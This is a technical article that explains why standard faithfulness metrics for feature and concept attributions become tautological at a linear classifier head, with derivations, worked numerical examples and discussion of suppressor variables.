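# Faithfulness metrics that become tautological when the explained layer is linear

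## What faithfulness metrics measure and when their result is fixed in advance

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. One common kind of explanation is a list of importance scores. If an image classifier labels a photograph "espresso", for example, the scores might show how much the foam and the cup's handle each contributed to that label. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model computes, rather than how convincing they look. A faithfulness metric measures this, usually by altering the parts ranked as important and recording how the model's output changes.

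When a model's output is just a weighted sum of the explained layer's activations plus a constant, algebra alone guarantees that several standard methods reach the best attainable faithfulness score, whatever the model has learned. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind for four methods and three metrics at the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and presented it as a guarantee of optimality. But the guarantee holds for every such classifier, trained or untrained, so it gives no information about any particular one.

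### A classifier in two parts

A classifier f can be split at any of its layers into two parts, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, turns the input x into a vector of activations a = h(x), the numbers that the layer outputs. The second part, g, turns those activations into logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. If the split is at an early layer, g is a deep nonlinear network. If it is at the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer, g is usually a linear head. For a single class, its output is y = aW + b, where W holds one weight per activation and b is a bias. The bias makes the map affine rather than strictly linear, but it cancels in any difference between two outputs.

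An explanation that lists hundreds or thousands of activations is hard to read, so many methods first rewrite the activations as concepts. A concept is a direction in activation space that should stand for something a person can name. Researchers collect k of these directions as the columns of a dictionary V and approximate each activation vector as a ≈ uV^T, where each coefficient in u is the amount of one concept. Fel and colleagues showed that several concept methods minimise the squared error of this approximation under different restrictions. K-means clustering allows each activation vector only one concept. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be orthogonal, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in u and V. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary and represents each activation vector with only a few of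 its concepts.

A good approximation does not show which concepts matter to the output. Grass may help to reconstruct a network's activations on photographs of St Bernards but do little to make the network classify them as St Bernards. To measure importance, Fel and colleagues pass the approximation uV^T to g in place of a and study how the logit changes as the coefficients vary. They can then score concepts with methods that other researchers built to score pixels.

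### How attribution methods assign importance

An attribution method assigns each input, activation or concept a number for its importance to an output. Let z = (z_1, …, z_k) be these parts, F(z) the output under study, usually the logit of one class, and φ_i the importance of part i. The baseline z′, often all zeros, represents the absence of every part. For concepts, z is the coefficient vector u and F(u) = g(uV^T). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the standard methods in a common form close to this one.

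The gradient, also known as saliency, is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in one part:

φ_i = ∂F/∂z_i

The gradient can be small for a part that matters, because a function can be steep on the way to a point and nearly flat at that point. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(z) = 1 − e^(−5z) at z = 1. Moving z from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is about 0.034.

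Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the value of the part:

φ_i = z_i · ∂F/∂z_i

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the flat example above, it recovers the full 0.993.

φ_i = (z_i − z′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂z_i (z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

Occlusion needs no gradients. It resets one part to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records the fall in the output:

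φ_i = F(z) − F(z with z_i set to z′_i)

The effect of removing a part can depend on which other parts are present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, deals with this by averaging. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. The parts arrive one at a time in random order, and the importance of part i is its average effect on arrival:

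φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for all 2^k sets, which takes too much computation for most models. SHAP is a family of methods that compute Shapley values with shortcuts or estimate them from samples.

RISE also works by hiding things at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered an image with thousands of random masks and took a pixel's importance to be the average class score over the masks that left it visible:

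φ_i = E[ F(m ⊙ z) given m_i = 1 ]

Here m is the random mask and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. RISE averages the model's outputs, whereas occlusion takes differences between them, so RISE gives even a pixel with no influence the average score of the masked images.

When parts interact, these rules give different answers. Take F(z) = z_1 z_2 at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign ½ to each part. Gradient times input and occlusion assign 1 to each, which adds up to twice the total change in the output. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to z_1 and 1 to z_2. Each calculation is correct, but the rules measure different things, so their results can differ when the function is nonlinear.

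### The metrics

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test of explanations that did not rely on human judgement. Earlier tests compared a heatmap with a box that a person had drawn around the object, and so penalised a heatmap that picked out the road as the reason for a "car" classification, even when the road really was the reason. Their deletion metric removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, and tracks the probability of the class. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as good. The insertion metric adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and a large area counts as good. With S_j as the set of the j most important parts, and apart from details of numerical integration:

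Deletion = average over j = 0, …, k of F(z with S_j set to baseline)

Insertion = average over j = 0, …, k of F(z′ with S_j restored)

The choice of baseline affects both deletion and insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues blank out regions with a constant colour for deletion but start insertion from a blurred picture, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, warns that the choice of baseline significantly affects every metric of this type. For concepts, the choice is simpler but just as arbitrary. C-Deletion sets coefficients to zero one at a time, and C-Insertion starts from a vector of zeros and restores them.

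Deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking of the parts. μFidelity also tests the sizes. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, introduced it as a plain "faithfulness" criterion. They draw many random subsets of the same size m, reset each subset to the baseline, and correlate the change in the output with the summed importance of the subset:

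μFidelity = correlation, over subsets S of size m, between Σ_{i in S} φ_i and F(z) − F(z with S set to baseline)

The best value is 1. Correlation does not depend on scale or offset, so doubling every importance score or adding the same constant to each leaves the result unchanged.

Infidelity drops that tolerance. In Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, it is the average squared gap between the change that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs, for random perturbations I of the input:

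Infidelity = E[ ( Σ_i I_i φ_i − (F(z) − F(z − I)) )² ]

The best value is 0. The formula treats each φ_i as a slope, the change in output per unit of input, so scores that a method has already multiplied by the input need rescaling before the comparison is valid.

Completeness concerns the total alone. It requires the importances to sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

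Σ_i φ_i = F(z) − F(z′)

It began as an axiom, a property that some researchers think every attribution method should have, but evaluators also use it as a test. Sarpong and Commey note that methods that satisfy the axiom then "pass trivially".

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared infidelity with two metrics from language processing. Comprehensiveness is the fall in a class's probability when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. They proved that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the metrics test different claims about the model, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which claim an explanation makes. A perfect score therefore supports, at most, the claim that its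 metric tests.

### When a score is tautological

A score is tautological when it follows from the method's formula and the layer's linearity alone. This requires the method to reach the best possible score for every choice of weights W, bias b, dictionary V and coefficient vector u. One practical check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and recompute the score, which stays at its optimum if it is tautological.

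This differs from a well-known sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey describe. That check also randomises the weights, but it tests whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on the model. Gradient times input passes because new weights produce new importances. At a linear head, the new importances are just as "faithful" to the random network as the old ones were to the trained network.

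The best possible score is a fixed number for some metrics but not for others. When the result is tautological, infidelity is always 0 and μFidelity is always 1, except in degenerate cases where the outputs do not vary and no correlation exists. The area under a C-Deletion curve still varies across models and images, and the algebra guarantees only that no other ordering of the same concepts could make it smaller. The curve can still show, for instance, that three concepts supply most of a logit, but it is not evidence that one of the guaranteed methods found a better ordering than another or that the dictionary was a good one.

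The linear relationship also holds only up to the logits. Petsiuk and colleagues drew their curves for probabilities, and softmax makes each probability depend on all the logits. Removing a concept may lower the logit for "lemon" but lower the logit for "orange" even more, so the probability of "lemon" can rise while its logit falls. Fel and colleagues state their guarantee for the logit of the class of interest, and it does not extend to probabilities without further argument.

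A perfect or near-perfect score can have very different causes. Sometimes every explanation would get that score. If a deletion test removes every part at once, the output falls by the same amount however the parts are ranked, so a random ranking scores as well as a careful analysis. Such a test is easy to spot because every method ties.

A test that one family of methods always passes is harder to notice when other explanations can fail it. Integrated gradients, for example, satisfies completeness for any differentiable function, linear or not, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Yeh and colleagues found several similar matches between infidelity and particular methods. When the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature at a time, the optimal explanation is the gradient. When single features are removed, the optimal explanation multiplied by the input is occlusion, and with a certain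 weighting of random subsets, this product is the Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues took these results as support for their metric because it unified methods that had seemed unrelated. The results also mean that the choice of perturbation largely determines which method scores best.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for explaining why an applicant was rejected. It uses a form of the Shapley value to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history, then gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. To expose the procedure's hidden choices, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a variant of μFidelity that gives its highest scores to exactly the lists of reasons the procedure selects. If the bank had used this metric to validate the procedure, the procedure would have passed every time.

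A linear head produces many such matches. Gradient times input satisfies completeness only if the function is linear, so it would fail at an earlier layer but passes at the last one. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the optimum on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity in the penultimate layer.

Other explanations can still fail at a linear layer. A linear head adds each concept's contribution to the logit, and that contribution is the concept's coefficient times its effective weight on the logit. Suppose one concept has a coefficient of 0.1 and an effective weight of 10, and another has a coefficient of 5 and an effective weight of 1. They contribute 1 and 5. The plain gradient includes only the weights, so it ranks the smaller contribution first and gets a worse deletion curve. The metric reflects a real difference between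 two formulas, but anyone could have worked it out on paper. Most problems with faithfulness scores at linear layers are of this kind.

A score can also be good because the explanation is good. When Petsiuk and colleagues explained why ResNet50, a 50-layer network, recognised a goldfish, RISE achieved a smaller deletion area than two rival methods, Grad-CAM and LIME. The network between the pixels and the probability is deep and nonlinear, and the formula for RISE does not guarantee that result.

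Even when a result is not fixed in advance, it depends partly on how well a method's formula suits the metric. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) argue in *Making Sense of Dependence* that deletion favours methods that pick out a few sharp regions, while insertion favours more spread-out maps that include useful secondary detail. They use this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion. The results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which were not fixed in advance, fit that account. On 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.50 for insertion, compared with 0.34 for LIME and 0.28 for DeepLIFT. For deletion, where lower is better, DeepLIFT scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044. The insertion scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across images, so the size of the gaps deserves some caution.

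### What rests on these scores

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose among explanation methods. Bhatt and colleagues proposed theirs because practitioners had many methods and few quantitative criteria for picking one. At a linear head, methods in the guaranteed family tie with each other, and methods outside it score well mainly by agreeing with the contribution formula.

People also use the scores to decide which layer to explain. Fel and colleagues applied eight attribution methods at four successive blocks of a ResNet50 and found that C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity all tended to improve towards the output. They took this, together with their theorems and separate measures of how well the dictionaries reconstruct the activations, as justification for the common practice of explaining the last layer. But the part of the network after the explained layer also gets simpler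 as that layer moves closer to the output. The importance scores could therefore improve even if the concepts got no better, and the last layer has an advantage that doesn't depend on what the network has learned there.

Outside research, a good score can be used to argue that people should trust an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues mention clinicians who need to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and developers who look for the spurious feature behind an error. In consumer credit, United States law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules says these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender whose model ended in a linear head could report a μFidelity of 1 for its list of concepts without checking whether the concept labelled "credit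 history" was related to credit history.

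## A linear model: why the standard attribution methods agree

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give different attributions on most networks, but identical ones when the output is a weighted sum. In that case, RISE gives the same attributions rescaled and shifted. A few lines of algebra show why, and which tests can still distinguish the methods.

### The derivation

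Write the logit of one class as a function of k concept coefficients:

g(u) = c_1 u_1 + … + c_k u_k + b

The effective weight of concept i on the logit is c_i. For a linear head, c_i is the dot product of the concept's direction and the class's weights, because substituting a = uV^T into aW + b gives uV^T W + b. Concept i contributes c_i u_i to the logit, measured from a baseline of zero for every concept.

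The gradient with respect to u_i is c_i everywhere, so gradient times input is c_i u_i. Integrated gradients averages the gradient on the way from the baseline to the input, but the average of a constant is the same constant:

φ_i = (u_i − 0) · ∫₀¹ c_i dα = c_i u_i

Occlusion subtracts two sums that differ in a single term, so the bias and all the other concepts cancel:

φ_i = g(u) − g(u with u_i set to 0) = c_i u_i

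For the Shapley value, the effect of a concept on arrival usually depends on which concepts arrived before it. In a sum it doesn't:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = (b + Σ_{j in S} c_j u_j + c_i u_i) − (b + Σ_{j in S} c_j u_j) = c_i u_i

The Shapley value averages this difference over all arrival orders. Every order gives the same number, so a calculation that normally needs 2^k outputs reduces to one multiplication.

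RISE takes one more step. Suppose that each random mask keeps each concept with probability p, independently of the others. Among the masks that keep concept i, every other concept supplies a fraction p of its contribution on average:

φ_i = b + c_i u_i + p Σ_{j≠i} c_j u_j = (1 − p) c_i u_i + [b + p Σ_j c_j u_j]

The bracket is the same for every concept. RISE therefore shrinks all the contributions by the same factor and adds the same constant to each, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Its scores generally don't add up to the change in the output, so RISE fails completeness even on a linear model.

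*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proved the equivalence for gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. The proof also covers DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, which pass importance backwards from the output, layer by layer. It does not cover the Shapley value or RISE, but the algebra above shows that the same ideas work for both.

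The agreement also requires every method to use the same baseline. If the baseline is some other vector u′, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all become c_i(u_i − u′_i), but gradient times input has no baseline and remains c_i u_i. The difference matters in practice because SHAP often uses the average of the data as its baseline. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the SHAP value of a linear model as the weight times the feature's value minus its mean.

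### A worked example with three concepts

Suppose a model has three concepts with effective weights c = (1.5, −2, 0.5), coefficients u = (2, 1, 8) and bias b = 0.4. The contributions are 3, −2 and 4, and the logit is 5.4. The table shows how several methods score the concepts and how the logit changes as the concepts are removed from highest score to lowest. The deletion score is the average of the four logits, and lower is better. The last column is μFidelity over all pairs of concepts.

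| Method | Importance of concepts 1, 2, 3 | Logit during deletion | Deletion score | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley value | 3, −2, 4 | 5.4, 1.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.40 | 1 |
| RISE with p = ½ | 4.4, 1.9, 4.9 | 5.4, 1.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1.5, −2, 0.5 | 5.4, 2.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.91 |
| Absolute value of the gradient | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | 5.4, 7.4, 4.4, 0.4 | 4.40 | −0.85 |

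The μFidelity column comes from three removals. Removing concepts 1 and 2 lowers the logit by 1, removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 7, and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 2. Each pair's contributions add up to exactly these amounts. The gradients for the same pairs add up to −0.5, 2 and −1.5, which correlate with the drops in the logit at about 0.91.

The plain gradient leaves out the coefficients, so it ranks concept 3 below concept 1. Taking absolute values, as many saliency maps do, puts concept 2 first even though it lowers the logit, and gives the worst of the six possible orders.

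The results in the table do not distinguish between the five methods in the first two rows, and changing the weights would not change that. The gradient's 0.91, however, depends on these particular weights and coefficients.

Small changes to the test can make the methods score differently. μFidelity compares subsets of equal size, so the constant that RISE adds to each score has no effect. If the correlation instead covers all seven non-empty subsets of the three concepts, the other four methods still score 1, but RISE drops to about 0.77 because larger subsets include more copies of the constant.

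The choice of baseline can also make the methods disagree. Suppose that the average coefficients over a dataset are (0, 1, 7), and that the deletion test resets concepts to these averages instead of to zero. Resetting concepts 1, 2 and 3 then lowers the logit by 3, 0 and 0.5. Gradient times input still puts concept 3 first and produces the curve 5.4, 4.9, 1.9, 1.9. Integrated gradients, given the same averages as its baseline, puts concept 1 first and produces 5.4, 2.4, 1.9, 1.9. Integrated gradients scores better only because it uses the same baseline as the test, but a researcher who saw only the two scores might conclude that it explains the model better.

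### Is the gradient unfaithful?

The gradient scores badly because it measures how sensitive the output is to each input, whereas the metric tests how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments: $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 that grows tenfold, for a final capital of $115,000. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, correctly show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Most of the final capital came from the first, as the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 correctly show. Ancona and colleagues call gradients local attributions and contributions global attributions.

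Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) prefer the gradient. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, they require a feature's score to be proportional to the change in the output when that feature changes. They prove that any method that meets this requirement either is equivalent to the gradient or rests on a worse approximation of the classifier. On a linear model the gradient meets the requirement everywhere, not just near one input, so by this definition the gradient, in the third row of the table, is the faithful attribution.

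Infidelity also favours the gradient, and here the linear case is especially clear. Because infidelity is an average squared error, finding the best explanation is an ordinary least-squares regression. With the perturbation I written as a column vector, and Δ(I) = F(z) − F(z − I) for the change it causes in the output, the solution is:

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)]

Yeh and colleagues derived an equivalent formula. The optimum depends on the distribution of I, which is why different perturbations favour different methods. On a linear model Δ(I) = Iᵀc, and the formula becomes:

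φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ] c = c

The perturbation distribution cancels out, so the weight vector is the unique best explanation for any choice of perturbations that together vary every concept independently enough for the inverse to exist. Its infidelity is exactly 0.

So the gradient, which came third in the table, now scores perfectly, and so do the contributions, but only after they are divided by u. If someone enters the raw contributions by mistake, the predicted fall in the logit from removing concept 3 is 8 × 4 = 32, when the true fall is 4. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing local and global explanations separately.

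Wrong explanations can also get a perfect score if the perturbations don't cover every direction. Suppose the only perturbation removes all three concepts at once. The logit falls by 5, so any φ with 2φ_1 + φ_2 + 8φ_3 = 5 has an infidelity of 0. One solution is φ = (2.5, 0, 0), which attributes the entire change to concept 1. Sparse dictionaries have a milder version of this problem. If a concept's coefficient is already zero, removing it changes nothing, so a test based on removals cannot reveal its weight.

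### Sensitivity-n and networks that are nearly linear

Ancona and colleagues turned the additive behaviour of linear models into a test for other networks. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n parts, the importances add up exactly to the effect of removing the set:

Σ_{i in S} φ_i = F(z) − F(z with S set to baseline)

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, and Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness when n is the total number of parts. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n on a linear model, and argued that none of them can on any nonlinear model. They reasoned that one score per part cannot represent interactions. If the effect of removing two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the scores must be wrong either for the pair or for one of its members.

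The second half of the result is slightly too strong for occlusion, which only requires that the parts do not interact. The function F(z) = z_1² + z_2² is not linear, yet occlusion passes for every n because each part contributes separately. Gradient times input fails on the same function because its scores are twice as large as they should be. Completeness alone is an even weaker requirement. Gradient times input also satisfies it on networks that have no biases and use only ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, because doubling the input doubles the output.

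Exact equality is too strict a standard for comparing methods on deep networks, so Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sides. For each input, they drew 100 random subsets of features at each size tested, from one feature to about 80% of all features, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs. Bhatt and colleagues later used the same calculation, at a single subset size, as their faithfulness criterion.

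One of the networks, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, was almost linear. It used word embeddings and one hidden layer of 250 units. All the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every subset size. Ancona and colleagues inferred that each word affected the output independently of its context. The network's accuracy was 87.3%, the same as that of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in order.

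The methods disagreed on less linear networks. In the LSTM, where internal gates multiply signals together, DeepLIFT no longer matched integrated gradients. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether features raised or lowered the output. Occlusion was best for single features but got steadily worse as the subsets of features grew.

The film-review network had a hidden layer of ReLU units and could have learned to use context, so its near-perfect correlations were evidence that it mostly did not. With a linear head, the architecture guarantees such correlations whatever the training.

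### What a perfect score leaves open: suppressor variables

These metrics compare an explanation with the model's output and don't use the correct label, so an explanation can describe the model exactly and still mislead someone who wants to know which features carry information about the target.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. A researcher records brain activity in two channels. The first contains the signal of interest s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the distractor:

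x_1 = s + d

x_2 = d

The best linear model is f = x_1 − x_2, which recovers s exactly. Suppose s = 1 and d = 3. Then the channels are x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 3, the output is 1, and the contributions are 4 and −3. The attribution to the second channel is faithful, because setting that channel to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. But if the heartbeat is independent of the signal, the second channel contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

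The model's output is unrelated to the second channel as well. When the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise by the same amount and the output stays at s. The deletion test shows a large effect because it changes one channel and holds the other fixed. The resulting readings, 4 and 0, could occur naturally only if the heartbeat disappeared and the signal quadrupled at the same time.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in a model. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes whose averages differed only in the first channel. The first channel's correlation with the class was 0.83, and the second's was 0.04. The best linear combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92 and gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

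Their remedy for linear models is to report an activation pattern, the covariance of each channel with the model's output, instead of the weights. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is the variance of s for the first channel and zero for the second, which correctly shows where the signal is. But the pattern is wrong as a prediction of what removal does, because it implies that deleting the second channel will have no effect. It fails Sensitivity-1, and a faithfulness metric would penalise it for assigning zero to the second channel, even though that zero is what makes the pattern useful to the surgeon.

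The problem extends to most popular attribution methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what each method gives on a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. If the noise in the two features has correlation ρ and standard deviations s_1 and s_2, the optimal weight on the suppressor is −ρs_1/s_2 times the weight on the informative feature. With ρ = 0.8 and s_1 three times s_2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's and has the opposite sign. The activation pattern gives the suppressor zero importance, but the gradient, integrated gradients, the usual form of SHAP, and LIME (which fits a linear model around one input) all give it non-zero importance.

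Wilming and colleagues also analysed a faithfulness test, pixel flipping, as if it were an attribution method. They measured how much the prediction error grew when they removed a feature, and found that removing the suppressor always increased the error if the noise was correlated. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that methods which credit suppressors will look faithful, because the metrics credit suppressors too. They propose instead the statistical association property, which requires that a method assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically related to the target.

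That requirement suits some purposes better than others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses linear models to compare two versions of the Shapley value, one that changes features independently of each other and one that respects their correlations. It tests both on credit risk and biological discovery, finds that a different version works better in each, and argues that neither is right in general. Someone predicting the effect of editing a single input needs to know about suppressors, but a biologist looking for genes related to a disease could waste years studying one.

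The distinction matters most when people use attributions to check a model for bias or shortcuts. A hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute such as sex because the attribute helps predict job performance. Or it might use the attribute to subtract its influence from another feature, such as a test score, which makes the output *less* dependent on the attribute. A faithful list of contributions shows a large number for the attribute in both cases, and deleting the attribute in the second case would introduce the bias that the model had removed. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the similar point that attributions alone cannot show whether an image classifier relies on a watermark as a shortcut or uses it to cancel noise.

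How often this happens in real models is less clear, because most of these examples are artificial and real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly, but its benchmark was built to contain suppressors and does not show how common they are elsewhere. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the activation-pattern approach beyond linear models.

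Checking each feature's relationship with the target separately would expose a pure suppressor, but it would also miss real interactions. If the target is the product of two independent coin flips, scored as +1 and −1, neither flip alone predicts it, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) argues for using causal knowledge instead. In its example, a patient's blood glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast. A high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading after a fast, so ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes. The paper's version calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level by hand, which breaks its link with diabetes, and the importance of breakfast falls to zero. The researcher must already know that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and the weights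 of a linear model don't contain that information.

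## Concept importance in the penultimate layer of image classifiers

The algebra for linear models fully applies to concepts from the penultimate layer of an image classifier. Several well-known concept methods work at or near this layer. ACE groups activations with K-means, ICE factorises them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) or principal component analysis (PCA), and CRAFT applies NMF after the network has averaged its features over the whole image. Fel and colleagues pointed out that the developers of all three chose a deep layer without quantitative or theoretical justification, and tried to provide it.

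### The layer experiment

Fel and colleagues ran their layer experiment on blocks B2 to B5 of a ResNet50, with concepts for ten ImageNet classes. Average C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity scores across the eight importance methods were all better in blocks closer to the output.

Between B5 and the logits, a ResNet50 only averages over image positions and applies the linear head, and both operations are linear. After B4, the activations still pass through a block of convolutions and ReLUs. B5 is therefore the only point on the curve where some of the scores can be derived algebraically in advance, and how much can be derived depends on the importance method. With c_i for a concept's effective weight and u_i for its coefficient, as before, most of the methods reduce to a short formula at a linear head. The last column uses the worked example from the previous section, with weights 1.5,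 −2 and 0.5 and contributions 3, −2 and 4.

| Method | Importance of concept i | Best possible C-Deletion? | μFidelity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | c_i u_i | Always | 1 |
| RISE | ½ c_i u_i + a constant | Always | 1 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | c_i | No guarantee | 0.91 |
| Sobol index | (c_i u_i)² / Σ_j (c_j u_j)² | Guaranteed only if no contribution is negative | 0.89 |
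| VarGrad | 0 | No guarantee | Undefined |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the coefficients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the same gradients. At a linear head the gradient never changes, so SmoothGrad is just the gradient and VarGrad gives every concept a zero. The Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1 and asks what share of the output's variance comes from each concept. In a sum, that share is proportional to the squared contribution, so the index cannot tell a concept that raises the logit from one that lowers it. With contributions of 3, −2 and 1, it would remove the −2 concept second and push the logit back up while a better order was still lowering it. (Fel and colleagues also adapted HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, whose result depends on the choice of kernel.)

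### Why the largest contribution should go first

Fel and colleagues proved two theorems about the penultimate layer that also apply to methods beyond the four they name. The first implies that any method that ranks concepts by contribution achieves the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion. The second implies that any method whose scores equal a positive multiple of the contributions plus a constant reaches a μFidelity of 1.

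The second theorem follows at once because contributions add up. The first takes a little more work. Call the contribution of concept i t_i.

1. After the removal of a set S, the logit is the original logit minus the sum of t_i over S.
2. The lowest logit after n removals therefore comes from the set of n concepts with the largest total contribution.
3. That set consists of the n largest contributions. If it left out a larger one and included a smaller one, swapping the two would increase the total.
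4. The best set of n + 1 concepts is the best set of n plus the next largest. So a single order, from largest to smallest, gives the lowest logit at every step, and the area under its curve is as small as possible.

Fel and colleagues introduced matroids because of step 4. A matroid is a family of sets with two properties. Every subset of a set in the family is also in the family, and given two sets of different sizes in the family, the smaller one can always gain an element found only in the larger one and still be in the family. In a matroid whose elements have fixed weights, a greedy algorithm that always picks the heaviest remaining element finds the heaviest set. Here the family consists of all sets of at most n concepts, and each concept's weight is its contribution.

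The assumption of fixed weights fails at earlier layers. Suppose the output is max(z_1, z_2) + z_3 at the point (5, 5, 1). Removing part 3 lowers the output from 6 to 5, while removing either of the others does nothing, so part 3 is the best single removal. But the best pair to remove is parts 1 and 2, which lowers the output to 1, so no order is best at both steps. Fel and colleagues stress that their result is "only true for the concepts in the penultimate layer".

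The theorem's general condition should require a strictly higher score for a strictly larger contribution. As stated, it requires only that concept i score at least as high as concept j whenever i's contribution is at least as large. VarGrad meets this condition at a linear head because all its scores are zero, but it doesn't rank the concepts.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, on which Fel is also an author, gave a shorter proof for linear models. The contribution that goes first is missing from k of the k + 1 points on the deletion curve, the second from k − 1 of them, and so on. If t_(j) is the contribution removed at step j and y is the original logit, then:

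C-Deletion = y − [ k·t_(1) + (k − 1)·t_(2) + … + 1·t_(k) ] / (k + 1)

By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products like this is largest when the largest multipliers are paired with the largest numbers. In the worked example, the result is 5.4 − (3 × 4 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 2)/4 = 1.40.

The optimal method for the same model changes if the test uses a different baseline. Picard and colleagues analysed a version of deletion that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a part instead of setting it to zero. On average this changes the output by half the part's weight, whatever the part's value, so only the weights matter. They concluded that the gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal, but their proof contains a sign error. Positive noise on a part with a positive weight raises the output, so perturbing the parts with the most negative weights first gives the lowest expected curve, and the gradient's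 order gives the highest. The claim would be true for noise between −1 and 0. With either kind of noise, the optimal method differs from the one for a zero baseline.

Picard and colleagues found a similar instability in a setting where no theorem applies. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on the pixels of over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a ResNet50, and how the methods ranked on the deletion metric depended heavily on the baseline.

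### From the theorem to the choice of layer

With that repair, both theorems are correct, and they support ranking concepts by contribution at the penultimate layer without comparing methods that all compute it. Fel and colleagues did roughly this when they adopted NMF on the penultimate layer with integrated gradients for the rest of their paper. They approximated the integral with 30 points, but one would have been enough because the gradient of a linear head is the same at every point.

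They also conclude that they had "justified the standard use of the last layer", but the theorems compare importance methods within one layer and don't compare layers.

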